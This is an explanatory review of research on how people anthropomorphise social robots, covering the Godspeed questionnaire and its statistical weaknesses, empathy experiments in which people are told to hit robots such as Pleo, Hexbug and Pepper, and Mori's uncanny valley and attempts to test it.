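# Anthropomorphism toward social robots: empathy experiments, the uncanny valley and measurement

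## What is anthropomorphism toward robots, and how is it measured?

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People anthropomorphize pets, gods and computers, and they readily do the same with social robots, which are physical robots that interact with people through social cues such as gesture, voice or facial expression. Examples include Sony's robot dog Aibo and NAO, a small humanoid that many research groups use in experiments. It takes very little to prompt anthropomorphism. In the 1940s the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of simple moving shapes, and viewers saw motives and emotions in them.

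When a person winces at seeing someone hit a robot, the reaction is usually called empathy, which means sharing or understanding what another seems to feel. The robot may feel nothing, and the person may know that. Some writers, most prominently the robot ethicist Kate Darling, have argued that such reactions could justify legal protection for robots. This argument relies on factual claims about what qualities people perceive in robots and how strongly they perceive them, so assessing it depends largely on how researchers measure those perceptions.

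### The observer and the robot

Researchers have not used the word "anthropomorphism" consistently. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a count of seven definitions across 57 studies from 2000 to 2020. The most common practice was to give no definition. The next most common was to use the definition in Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's *On seeing human* (2007), which treats anthropomorphism as something the observer does when reading human motives and emotions into a nonhuman agent's behaviour. Other studies used the word for the robot's physical shape instead.

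Axelsson and Shevlin propose using "anthropomorphism" only for what the user perceives, and "anthropomimesis" for the designer's work of building in human-like features. This work produces human likeness, which is how closely a robot's looks, movement or behaviour resemble a person's. Whether a robot has a nose doesn't depend on who is looking, but whether it seems sad does. Axelsson and Shevlin expect human likeness and anthropomorphism to rise together in most cases. But they note that people also anthropomorphise machines with hardly any human features, and that heavy-handed imitation can look fake and reduce anthropomorphism. The distinction also matters for responsibility, as they would hold the designer, not the user, accountable for harm that follows from an impression that aggressive design produced.

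Existing measures don't clearly separate a robot's human-like appearance from people's impression that it has a mind. The ABOT database catalogues human-like robots by observable features, such as eyelashes and noses, and uses these to predict how human-like people will find a robot. Godspeed, the most popular questionnaire in the field, is similarly ambiguous because a rater who marks a robot as "humanlike" may be thinking of its face or of a mind it seems to have.

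Epley and colleagues explain anthropomorphism by people's knowledge of human beings and two motives. Everyone has a rich model of how a person works, but few people have one of how a robot works, so they apply the human model until they have something better. Human cues bring that model to mind, and *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists body shape, voice, gesture and a sense that the robot belongs to one's own group. The first motive is the wish to understand and predict, which psychologists call effectance. It grows when an agent is hard to predict and predicting it matters. The second is the wish for company. According to *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, people who need social connection search for it around them and invent it when necessary. On this account, a lonely person facing an erratic robot with a face should anthropomorphise it a great deal, while the engineer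 who wrote its control software should do so rather little.

### Behaviour, physiology and questionnaires

In *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots*, Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) describe ways to measure how people perceive robots. They rated observing people's behaviour as the most reliable method. The time someone spends playing with a robot is a fair indicator of how much fun it is, and experimenters who study robot mistreatment can time how long a person hesitates before hitting the robot. But many inner states never show in behaviour, and scoring video is slow. The same act can also have several causes. For example, a person may hesitate to hit a robot because it looks expensive. Gaze is another possible measure. Minato and colleagues tested whether people look at an android differently from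 how they look at a human, but had no reliable result by 2009.

Sensors for skin conductance and heart rate track arousal while the person is still with the robot. They do not show which emotion the arousal reflects, so anger and joy can look alike. They can also miss reactions that people report. When Nonaka and colleagues had people watch a virtual humanoid pick up and place objects, heart rate was unrelated to the robot's motion, although ratings of fear and surprise varied with its speed.

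Questionnaires are quick, and they are the most direct way to find out whether a person thinks, for example, that a robot is conscious. But people fill them in afterwards, from memory, and may choose the socially acceptable answer, as when an adult doesn't want to admit having felt sorry for a toy.

### The Godspeed questionnaire

Bartneck and colleagues wrote for robot developers, who tended to make up their own questions for each study. As a result, nobody knew whether the questions worked or could compare the answers across laboratories. They argued that psychologists have as much reason to distrust an engineer's untested questionnaire as engineers have to distrust a psychologist's untested voltmeter. They took existing scales for five concepts that had come up in their own research, rewrote the items in a single format, and called the set Godspeed because it was meant to help robot makers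 on their journey.

Each item is a pair of opposing words with the numbers 1 to 5 between them, a format known as a semantic differential.

| Scale | Pairs | Examples (1 / 5) | Cronbach's alpha in the 2009 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 5 | fake / natural; machinelike / humanlike | 0.856 to 0.929 |
| Animacy | 6 | dead / alive; stagnant / lively | 0.702 |
| Likeability | 5 | unfriendly / friendly; awful / nice | 0.842 to 0.923 |
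| Perceived intelligence | 5 | incompetent / competent; foolish / sensible | 0.75 to 0.769 |
| Perceived safety | 3 | anxious / relaxed; agitated / calm | none for these pairs |

For perceived safety, raters judge their own state rather than the robot. The quiescent/surprised pair is scored in the opposite direction from the other safety pairs. A 5 means more surprise and therefore less ease, so researchers must reverse the score before averaging.

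Suppose a visitor rates a reception robot 2 on fake/natural, 3 on machinelike/humanlike, 2 on unconscious/conscious, 3 on artificial/lifelike and 4 on moving rigidly/moving elegantly. The visitor's anthropomorphism score for the robot is the mean of these ratings, 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8, and averaging over all the visitors gives the robot's score. Bartneck and colleagues warned against reading this score as an absolute value, because culture, personality and earlier experience with robots may all shift it, and they expected the same experiment to give different results twenty years later. They intended it for comparisons, for instance between two versions of one robot. If a smoother gait raises the mean to 3.4 among similar visitors, that suggests the new gait makes the robot seem more humanlike. The mean also hides differences between the five ratings. Ratings of 4, 4, 1, 4 and 1 also average 2.8,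 but they describe a natural-looking robot that moves stiffly and seems to have no mind.

### Consistency is not validity

Averaging five answers makes sense only if the five go together. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and each variance measures how much the raters' scores differ. If people who give high marks on one item also give high marks on the rest, the totals spread widely, the fraction shrinks and alpha approaches 1. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. Bartneck and colleagues adopted 0.7, a commonly used minimum.

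The reported Cronbach's alpha for anthropomorphism was 0.878 in one study. In another, it was 0.929 when people rated a human, 0.923 for an android and 0.856 for a masked android. Animacy, at 0.702, was barely above the usual threshold of 0.7. Alpha rises with the number of items, so a longer scale can score higher even if its items are no more closely correlated. For six items with similar variances, an alpha of 0.702 corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.28.

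A high alpha shows that answers to a scale's items are consistent with one another, but not what the items measure. Five questions about a person's shoe size would have an alpha near 1 but would be useless as a test of intelligence. Alpha also can't show whether two scales with different names measure the same thing, because it is calculated from the items of only one scale.

Godspeed is weak at separating the concepts it measures. The pair artificial/lifelike appears under both anthropomorphism and animacy, so the same opinion counts towards two scores. Bartneck and colleagues noticed the overlap, thought it natural because being alive is part of being human-like, and advised users to check the correlation between the two scores. They reported no factor analysis, the standard statistical method for finding how many clusters the items form and which items belong to each. For likeability,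 they kept two pairs, unkind/kind and unpleasant/pleasant, that Jennifer Monahan had dropped from the source scale after a factor analysis. They reasoned that later users could remove them.

Ho and MacDorman (2010), in *Revisiting the uncanny valley theory*, tested the scales with video clips of robots and computer-animated characters. Anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability correlated with one another at 0.67 to 0.89, so any two of these scales shared between 45 and 79 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). This overlap indicates poor discriminant validity, meaning poor evidence that the scales measure different things. One likely reason is that raters with a good general impression of a robot mark it high on everything. Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng, in *Perception and evaluation in human-robot interaction*, attribute part of the overlap to the wording, because several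 word pairs have a pleasant end and an unpleasant one, and some, such as awful/nice, mix more than one kind of judgment.

Ho and MacDorman wanted to study the uncanny valley, the dip that roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in people's affinity for robots that look almost, but not quite, human. Looking for the dip requires plotting human likeness against an emotional response, and if the two scales measure nearly the same thing, the points will fall along a line. So they built new scales for perceived humanness and for eeriness, the cold, uneasy feeling that such robots may provoke. Ratings on the two were almost uncorrelated (r = .02), but Ho and MacDorman had set out to make the scales independent. The low correlation also does not mean that humanness and eeriness are unrelated, because r measures only straight-line relations and Mori proposed a curve.

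The new scales were also flawed, because the characters' ratings fell into two tight clusters, one of robots and one of computer-animated humans, with a wide gap between them. For *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect* (2017), Ho and MacDorman had 30 people sort 12 characters into categories and judge which adjectives mattered for each, then tested the revised items on 1,311 students. The revised humanness scale has five pairs of opposing terms, including inanimate/living and mechanical movement/biological movement. The eeriness pairs include dull/freaky, bland/uncanny and predictable/eerie. Their low end is dullness rather than comfort, which probably helps keep general liking out of the score. Eeriness remained almost uncorrelated with humanness (r = .04), and the characters' ratings were more spread out.

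### The case for a common standard

Weiss and Bartneck (2015), in *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, replied that Ho and MacDorman had used video clips, whereas Godspeed is meant for people who have met an actual robot. That is a fair reason to repeat the test with physical robots, but not to expect a different result. They also cited a study by Ruijten and colleagues in which the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale appeared to measure the same concept as two other anthropomorphism scales. This is some evidence that the scale captures anthropomorphism, but it doesn't show whether the scale can distinguish anthropomorphism from likeability.

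Their better argument is the practical one that an imperfect instrument everybody uses is more useful than a superior one nobody uses, because it lets laboratories check one another's results. Godspeed is plainly more widely used than its alternatives. Bartneck (2023), in *Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, counts translations into 19 languages and describes it as one of the most cited and used questionnaires in human-robot interaction research.

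Results from the Godspeed questionnaire have been hard to compare across studies. Weiss and Bartneck found 69 studies that had used it by October 2014, on 35 different robots, but only 43 publications gave means and standard deviations. They could not pool the results as they had hoped, so they reviewed the 18 studies that used the robot NAO. Only six of these had used all five Godspeed scales, and the findings on how behaviour and task affect the ratings conflicted. In one picture-based experiment, people who had dealt with NAO before rated it less intelligent than newcomers did. This fits the psychological account of anthropomorphism, which predicts that people rely less on their knowledge of humans as they come to understand the machine better. However, Weiss and Bartneck could not tell what the participants' earlier experience with NAO had been.

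Researchers also alter the scales to suit their studies. *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot* (2026), an experiment with the humanoid robot Pepper, dropped the item on rigid or elegant movement and added mechanical/organic from the original animacy scale. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the anthropomorphism items to chatbots, leaving out the movement item and adding a verbal label to each number. These changes are sensible enough, but they mean that two studies reporting a "Godspeed anthropomorphism" score may not have measured quite the same thing.

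### Newer instruments

George Mason University runs the HRI Scale Database, which grades questionnaires on how well their creators documented and tested them. Its *Godspeed scale* page gives Godspeed 23 per cent, but ticks four of 13 criteria, which would make 31 per cent, so the posted figure may be one criterion short. Godspeed gets credit for defining its concepts, listing its items and reporting reliability, but none for factor analysis or a test of validity. Denying it credit for validity is slightly harsh, because Bartneck and colleagues did report a small test of the safety items, in which 16 people felt less relaxed and more surprised the faster a robot arm moved. On the same checklist, the database's *Uncanny Valley Effect* page (2025) gives Ho and MacDorman's revised scales 69 per cent. The reviewers' criticisms include an ambiguous definition and the lack of a confirmatory factor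 analysis on a new sample.

Godspeed's gaps are common in the field. *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2024 review by Vagnetti, Camp and colleagues, examined 27 instruments for social and domestic robots. Researchers had tested 26 of them for internal consistency, but only four for broader reliability, which includes whether the same person gives similar answers on another occasion, and only two for whether they work across cultures. The review excluded studies primarily concerned with measuring anthropomorphism and mentions Godspeed only briefly, so it does not evaluate Godspeed itself.

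Two instruments from 2025 were developed more thoroughly. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) presents a 12-item scale to replace only the perceived safety part of Godspeed. In the first comparison, 104 people watched three videos, one of them of a large robotic arm flinging a person out of a chair, then rated each on both scales and ranked the robots by danger. The new scale predicted the rankings better, scoring 511 to Godspeed's 607 on a standard index of model fit where lower is better. It also did better, 600 to 732, when a second group of 124 ranked the robots by safety, which is what Godspeed's scale is meant to measure. In a live test with 21 people and a four-legged Spot robot, ratings of danger rose slightly when the robot walked faster.

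The other questionnaire, presented in *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025), is far broader and covers chatbots and virtual characters as well as robots. The work began with a survey of conference papers on virtual agents, in which 81 studies had used 89 questionnaires, 76 per cent of which appeared in only one paper. Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues then worked with more than 100 researchers to reduce 189 measured concepts to 19. The ASAQ has a 90-item version for close study and a 24-item version for a quick profile. It scores human-like appearance and human-like behaviour separately, whereas Godspeed combines looks, movement and apparent consciousness in one score. The appearance and behaviour scales each have an alpha of 0.84, but values across the whole questionnaire range from 0.60 to 0.86, so some parts fall below the 0.7 minimum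 set for Godspeed. Much of the testing also relied on people watching videos of someone else with an agent, so it is open to the objection that Weiss and Bartneck raised against Ho and MacDorman.

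## Do people feel empathy for robots?

Several researchers have tested for empathy by telling people to hurt a robot and watching what they do. The best-known attempt is a workshop that Kate Darling ran with Hannes Gassert, one of the organisers of the Lift technology conference in Geneva. The 2013 conference ran from 6 to 8 February (CERN, *Lift 2013*, 2013), and the journalist Fisher places the workshop in the same month (*Is It OK to Torture or Murder a Robot?*). The robots were Pleos, toy dinosaurs with big eyes and rubbery green skin that respond to touch and whimper when held up by the tail.

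### The Pleo workshop

Darling's *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (2021) gives the fullest account. About 30 conference-goers split into five groups, each with a Pleo robot dinosaur. They played with it, named it and made it a costume for a fashion show. After about 45 minutes, Darling and Gassert had the groups tie their robots to the table legs and sent everyone out for coffee. When they returned, the organisers said the robots had tried to escape and needed corporal punishment. Some participants tapped their robots softly on the back. One gathered a Pleo into her arms, and another took out the batteries, explaining a little sheepishly that she wanted to spare it the pain.

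Darling and Gassert then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. They had expected at least some people to say that it was only a robot, but nobody would use the tools. They then told the groups that anyone who hit another group's Pleo with the hammer could save their own group's. One woman tried, but stopped mid-swing, petted the robot and gave up. Finally, they threatened to wreck every Pleo in the room unless someone used the hatchet on one, and a man volunteered his own group's. It took him several blows, and everyone went quiet.

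In the discussion afterwards, everyone agreed that a Pleo is an unfeeling machine. People said that mistreating one made them uncomfortable, but most of them thought that legal protection for robots would be ridiculous. Darling compares this to the reception of the early animal rights movement in the West, when people accepted that cruelty felt wrong but thought that legislation went too far.

Darling herself says the workshop "wasn't science", and accounts of it differ on basic facts. Improbable Research's *Abusing robots* (2013) quotes her as saying there were four groups, while Zuckerman's notes on one of her talks, *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, describe six robots and a room of legal scholars.

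Group pressure could explain a good deal of what happened. The participants could all see each other, and once the first few had protested, hitting a robot would have meant defying the group. Someone who privately thought of the Pleo as a toy had good reason to keep quiet, so the 30 refusals are closer to one observation than to 30. The staging also encouraged people to refuse. They had made the costumes themselves, and the tale of the naughty dinosaurs invited them to play along, which many did while giggling. Darling calls the participants "unsuspecting", but the workshop was titled "Harming and Protecting Robots", and anyone who had read its description in IEET's *Harming and Protecting Robots* (2014) as an exploration of "the psychology of hurting and killing robots" could have guessed what they would be asked to do.

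Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the learner. An experimenter urged participants to give the robot stronger and stronger electric shocks, and every participant went to the maximum of 450 volts, according to *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, a later study of whether people will switch off a robot that objects. The robots and tasks differed from those in Geneva, so the comparison is loose, but this result makes it hard to interpret the Geneva refusals as a fixed response to robots in general.

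The workshop also had no comparison object. According to Zuckerman, Andy Sellars, a lawyer in the audience, objected that stuffed animals might have produced the same result. Darling replied that the sociologist Sherry Turkle had found that children distinguish between robots and stuffed animals. In 2021, Darling described a rough test of a similar question, which the radio show Radiolab ran in 2011. Six children of about seven or eight held three things upside down for as long as they felt comfortable. They put a live hamster down after eight seconds on average and a Furby, a furry toy robot that says "Me scared!" when inverted, after about a minute. They held a Barbie doll until their arms got tired, at around five minutes. The sample was small, but the difference between the two toys suggests that the children were responding to the Furby's behaviour and not just to its being a toy.

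### The Hexbug experiment

Darling's next study, *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015), dealt with most of these problems. The researchers tested people individually, assigned them to conditions at random and used a robot with very little charm, the Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. The 101 participants came from university mailing lists and were 29 on average. They knew the study was about human-robot interaction but not that anyone would ask them to hit something.

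Each participant first watched a Hexbug, which either ran around a small enclosure or lay still. Two thirds of them then read a short text about it, and the rest read nothing. One version introduced the robot as "Frank", who was friendly and easily distracted, liked the colour red and had recently enjoyed playing with some other bugs. The other gave the robot a history but no personality, in which "this object" had been around the lab for a few months, had got out of the building the previous week and had behaved oddly since. Crossing the three story conditions with the two movement conditions gave six groups of 16 to 18 people. The experimenter then put a mallet in the participant's dominant hand and told them to strike "the object" or, in the Frank groups only, "Frank".

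The main measure was hesitation time, the seconds between the end of the instruction and the blow. If a participant's question showed they had misheard, timing restarted after the answer. It did not restart for other questions, such as whether the blow would hurt the robot. Darling and colleagues scored each refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation they had recorded. This doesn't affect their statistical tests, which used only the order of the times, but it does affect the means. If the longest hesitation were 20 seconds, for example, one refusal in a group of 17 would raise that group's mean by about a second. Darling and colleagues don't report how many people refused, although a refusal is better evidence of reluctance than a short delay.

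After the test, participants filled in three of the four parts of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a standard questionnaire that treats empathy as a lasting personality trait. The fantasy subscale measures how readily people identify with characters in films and books. Empathic concern measures how readily they feel compassion for others, and personal distress measures how readily they become anxious when others have a bad time. Darling and colleagues left out the fourth part, on taking other people's perspectives, because they thought it was too intellectual for such a simple robot. For each subscale, they split participants at the median into a high and a low group.

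| Comparison | Mean hesitation (seconds) | p below |
|---|---|---|
| "Frank" story / no story | 5.44 / 3.53 | 0.045 |
| Experience story / no story | 6.06 / 3.53 | 0.047 |
| Moving / still robot | 4.84 / 5.13 | not significant |
| Any story / no story, still robot | 6.45 / 2.58 | 0.004 |
| Any story / no story, moving robot | 5.05 / 4.44 | 0.384 |
| High / low empathic concern | 6.39 / 3.55 | 0.005 |
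| High / low fantasy | 5.59 / 4.33 | 0.385 |
| High / low personal distress | 5.56 / 4.26 | 0.249 |

Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

### How strong is the story effect?

The two main story results are weaker than they look. Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p values, to about 0.09. Darling and colleagues also didn't correct for running two tests, although they did correct their later comparisons. The usual correction would require p below 0.025, and neither result meets it. The two results also add little support to each other because both rely on the same no-story group. If the people in that group happened to strike quickly, both stories would appear to have an effect.

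The result for still robots is much stronger. It would remain significant even if one doubled its p value and corrected for all four comparisons in its set (0.004 × 2 × 4 = 0.032). But Darling and colleagues split the data this way after seeing the overall results, and they had predicted that movement would increase hesitation. For moving robots, the stories made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that some participants disliked insects, or that the Hexbug's crude scuttling fell short of the expectations the stories had raised. Either could be true. They report no direct test of whether the story effect differed between moving and still robots, so the contrast may be partly noise.

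The wording of the instruction also complicates the results. Only the Frank groups heard a name when told to strike, so their delay could come from the name rather than the story. The name can't be the whole explanation, since people who had read the experience story hesitated at least as long before striking "the object". But both story groups had just read a puzzling text, and some people may have paused to work out what it had to do with the mallet. A third text, such as a dull description of the Hexbug's motor, would have shown whether reading alone slows people down.

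### Compassion or caution?

Earlier experiments couldn't rule out that people hesitate only because the robot looks expensive. The best evidence against this explanation in the Hexbug study is the link between hesitation and empathic concern. If people were only protecting a valuable object, those with high empathic concern would have no more reason to hold back than anyone else, yet they waited nearly three seconds longer. Among people who saw a still robot, empathic concern had a moderate correlation with hesitation if they had read a story about the robot (0.37) and a weak negative one if they had not (−0.12). Price alone doesn't easily explain why the story made a difference.

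This doesn't settle the matter, because a correlation of 0.37 in a group of about 34 people leaves most of the variation unexplained. Compassionate people may also be more careful with other people's property, or more worried about upsetting the experimenter. And participants answered the empathy questions after the test, so hesitating to hit Frank may have led some to describe themselves as more soft-hearted. Darling and colleagues assume that this didn't happen, on the grounds that the questionnaire measures a stable trait, but it would have been safer to give it a week earlier. Their conclusion that "at least empathy is implicated in the hesitation" seems about right.

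Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people why they had hesitated to hit a robot. Participants spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 cm tall. They drew it, watched it mime, and then answered its questions about what to put on a shopping list. Later the experimenter handed them safety goggles and a metal mallet, said that this Pepper was shatterproof, and told them to hit it hard on the head once. The experimenter stopped them as soon as they stood up to do it. Only three of the 65 people in the interview sample refused.

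In interviews, people gave many reasons for hesitating, often more than one. Thirty were still taking in the instruction, 25 worried about the cost, 18 were thinking about the mallet itself, and 13 feared that the robot might react, perhaps by hitting back. Seven were working out how to do the most damage, including one who had taken the word "shatterproof" as a challenge. The length of a delay therefore doesn't show whether someone felt sorry for Pepper.

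Hesitation time can also miss empathy. Thirty-seven people said they hadn't wanted to hit the robot but thought the experiment required it, and 31 were relieved when they didn't have to. Sixteen reported some connection with Pepper, and several compared hitting it to hitting a child or a puppy. Many of these people had stood up without protest. Seven others said they had thought or felt nothing.

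The interviews weaken the Hexbug result less than they might seem to. Pepper is large and obviously expensive, and the speech about shatterproof robots gave people a lot to take in, so worries about money and confusion probably played a bigger part than they would with a toy. Random assignment also means that surprise at the mallet should slow every group about equally, so it can't explain why one group is slower than another. The absolute length of a pause means little, though, because reactions other than empathy contribute to it. In a companion paper from the same experiment, *Investigating the effect of cardio-visual synchrony on prosocial behaviour* (2023), Riddoch and Cross report that making Pepper's lights flash in time with the participant's heartbeat had no effect on hesitation, and they question whether the method is an appropriate measure of attachment.

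### Evidence that doesn't depend on hesitation

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed people two videos of a Pleo, one of friendly treatment and one of torture. The torture video produced more physiological arousal, more negative feelings and expressions of compassion for the robot. Since nobody had to hit anything, fear of a repair bill or of disobeying an experimenter can't explain the reaction. Some participants had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand and the others had never seen one, but this made no difference. That casts some doubt on the idea that the Geneva participants balked because they had bonded with their dinosaurs, though they had spent about 45 minutes playing with the robots, naming them and dressing them up. The study's weakness is that a torture scene may be unpleasant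 to watch whether or not the viewer feels anything for the victim.

Brain recordings suggest that people respond to robots only partly as they do to other people. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) showed 15 adults pictures of human and robot hands in painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger, and in harmless ones. They measured the P3, a brain wave that peaks roughly a third of a second after a picture appears. The later part of the wave was larger for painful pictures than for harmless ones with both kinds of hand. The earlier part was larger for painful pictures only when the hand was human, but the difference between human and robot hands fell just short of statistical significance, and the sample was small.

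In Marieke Wieringa's doctoral research at Radboud University, participants could either shake a robot or do a boring task. They were more likely to choose the boring task if the robot made pitiful noises, according to International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds*. heise online's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?* adds that people who had shaken a whimpering robot felt more pity for it and were unwilling to do it again. Choosing a boring task to spare a robot is harder to attribute to confusion than a pause of a few seconds, but participants might still have been avoiding an irritating noise. Repeating the experiment with a robot that made an equally unpleasant sound with no hint of pain, like a smoke alarm, would show whether they were responding to the apparent pain or just the noise.

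A robot's appearance, as well as its sounds, may affect how much empathy people feel for it. Darling and colleagues describe a video study by Laurel Riek's group in which people said they felt sorrier for humanoid robots than for mechanical ones and would rather save the humanoid ones in an earthquake. In *Feeling with a robot*, people were also more ready to recognise and share the emotions of human-like robots than those of technical-looking ones.

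### Physical robots and robots on screens

Much of this evidence comes from videos, but Darling and colleagues suggested that people may respond differently to a robot in the room. In the Pleo video study, people who scored higher on the fantasy subscale reacted more strongly to the torture, whereas in the Hexbug study, people with more empathic concern hesitated longer. They suggested that a robot on a screen may appeal to the imagination, as a film character does, while a physical one may draw on ordinary compassion. Little evidence supports this idea so far. The two studies used different robots, tasks and measures, and people with high fantasy scores also hesitated somewhat longer over the Hexbug, though not reliably.

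A more direct comparison, Stela Seo's *A Simulated Robot versus a Real Robot* (2015), found that people felt more empathy for a physical robot than for a simulated one. *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, a conference paper Seo wrote with four colleagues, reports the same result, but the Hexbug paper reports it backwards. In the experiment, a NAO robot controlled by a hidden operator played Sudoku and chatted with the participant. It gradually began to malfunction and said it was afraid of losing its memory, and then a researcher erased the memory. Twelve people went through this with a physical NAO, 14 with an animated one on a screen, and 13 with an animated one that a see-through display placed on the real table. They then rated their feelings on 24 adjectives, for a total between 24 and 120. The mean score was 66 for the physical robot, 55 for the screen version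 and 56 for the see-through display version.

The difference is modest, about a tenth of the scale, and may have other causes, since the simulated robots looked smaller and made no motor noise. The figures for the physical robot are also identical to those of a group of 12 in an earlier test of the same scenario, so the same people probably took part in both tests. If those 12 were unusually sympathetic, both results would be too high.

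In one version of that earlier test, nothing bad happened to the physical robot. That version scored 55, the same as the one in which the on-screen robot lost its memory. Seo suggests that people may have felt no empathy for the simulated robots at all. The Pleo videos did upset people, but they showed a real robot being harmed, whereas Seo's simulated NAO was an animation. Empathy may therefore depend on whether the robot is real or animated, rather than on whether it is in the room or on a screen. An experiment could test this by showing people a live NAO, a film of the same NAO and an animated copy.

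## Do robots that look nearly human repel people?

People may feel sorrier for humanoid robots than for mechanical ones, but in 1970 Masahiro Mori, then a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed that adding human features to a robot increases sympathy only up to a point. He published the short essay in *Energy*, a magazine from a Japanese subsidiary of Standard Oil, and by his own account nobody responded to it. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the first complete English translation that he authorised, compares making robots look human to climbing a mountain, where the climber mostly gains height but has to cross a valley on the way.

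### Mori's curve

The horizontal axis of Mori's graph is human likeness, and the vertical axis is *shinwakan*, which the 2012 translation renders as "affinity". An industrial robot sits near the origin because it has no face or legs and people feel hardly anything for it. A toy robot with a face, two arms and two legs is halfway up the first hill, since children grow attached to such toys. A realistic prosthetic hand is near the bottom of the valley. It may have wrinkles, veins and fingerprints, but someone who shakes it finds it limp and cold, and affinity drops below zero. The curve then climbs to a healthy person at the second peak. Mori put the bunraku puppet, a figure from Japanese musical theatre, on this last slope. He admitted that it looks less realistic up close than the prosthetic hand, but thought that an audience sitting at a distance and absorbed in the play would respond to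 it almost as to a person.

Mori expected movement to make the hills higher and the valley deeper. A switched-off industrial robot is only a greasy machine, but people start to warm to it if its gripper speeds up and slows down like a human hand. A prosthetic hand becomes eerier when it starts to move. The timing of the movement also matters. One robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial face muscles, and its smile turned creepy when it played at half speed.

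Mori advised designers to stop at the first peak, with a moderately human design that people like, rather than risk the valley to reach the second. He pointed out that eyeglasses can be charming even though they look nothing like eyeballs, and suggested that a stylish artificial hand might serve its owner better than a realistic one. He also guessed that the eerie feeling is part of a self-preservation instinct that keeps people away from nearby dangers such as corpses, though he said he had not thought deeply about this.

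Mori based the uncanny valley on intuition, not data. In the interview *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012), he said the intuition was prompted by a childhood dislike of wax figures and by the electronic prosthetic hands then in development. He agreed that no robots looked human in 1970, and described the idea as advice to designers more than a scientific statement.

### What would count as a valley?

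To test the curve, researchers must first decide what *shinwakan* means. Early English versions translated it as "familiarity". Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *My Robotic Doppelgänger*, consulted Japanese linguists, found the word in no dictionary and settled on "likeability". *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) shows why familiarity is a poor fit. If zero familiarity means complete novelty, a robot at the bottom of the valley, where the curve is below zero, would have to be more than completely novel. Likeability can go below zero, but it is too broad. A viewer can like the conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express* and still find the animation uncanny, and people can dislike a robot that isn't eerie. So if one study finds a dip using eeriness ratings and another finds none using likeability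 ratings, they don't necessarily contradict each other.

The horizontal axis, human likeness, also has a problem. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, notes that Mori placed a stylised theatre mask of an old man much closer to human than a mask of an emaciated ghost, although the old man's mask is no more realistic. The placement makes sense only if likeness includes what an object represents as well as how it looks, and most experiments measure only how it looks.

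To show an uncanny valley, a study must also find that affinity rises, falls and recovers as human likeness increases. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) describes this pattern as an N. A study needs at least four levels of likeness to show it. People's dislike of a single android is weak evidence of the valley, because they may dislike it for being ugly or badly made.

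### Testing the curve

Bartneck and colleagues tested one part of the curve, the climb from android to human. They compared the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro with Geminoid HI-1, an android built as his double, so the man and the machine were equally attractive. Each of 32 Japanese students sat a metre away from Ishiguro, the android, and the android wearing a visor with lights, meant to make it look less human, in varying order. Each figure asked the student a simple question, such as which university they attended, and thanked them for the answer. For half the students, the figures glanced around and made small movements, while for the others they stared straight ahead and moved only their lips and eyelids.

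The students rated Ishiguro as more human-like than the android (p below 0.001), but did not reliably like him more (p = 0.544) or find him less eerie (p = 0.257). Movement did not reliably affect likeability (p = 0.853). Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the uncanny valley "can no longer be used to hold back development" of realistic androids.

That conclusion is too strong. Failing to find a difference among 32 people doesn't show that there is none. When the researchers looked only at each student's first meeting, with 10 or 11 students per figure, even the difference in human-likeness disappeared. A comparison too small to detect that difference between a man and a machine would easily miss a moderate difference in liking. The researchers also suggest that the students may have used two standards, judging the android as likeable for a robot and Ishiguro as likeable for a man. And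 since the visor failed to make the android look less human, the experiment had in effect only two levels of human-likeness. The result is evidence against a deep valley at this android's level, but it can't show whether there is a valley at other levels.

Mathur and Reichling (2016), in *Navigating a social world with robot partners*, collected photographs of 80 real robot faces through a systematic internet search. Likeability ratings rose as the faces became more human, then fell, then rose again as they became nearly human. A series of digitally edited faces gave a similar result. But few of the 80 faces were very close to human, so the study had little data on the second rise.

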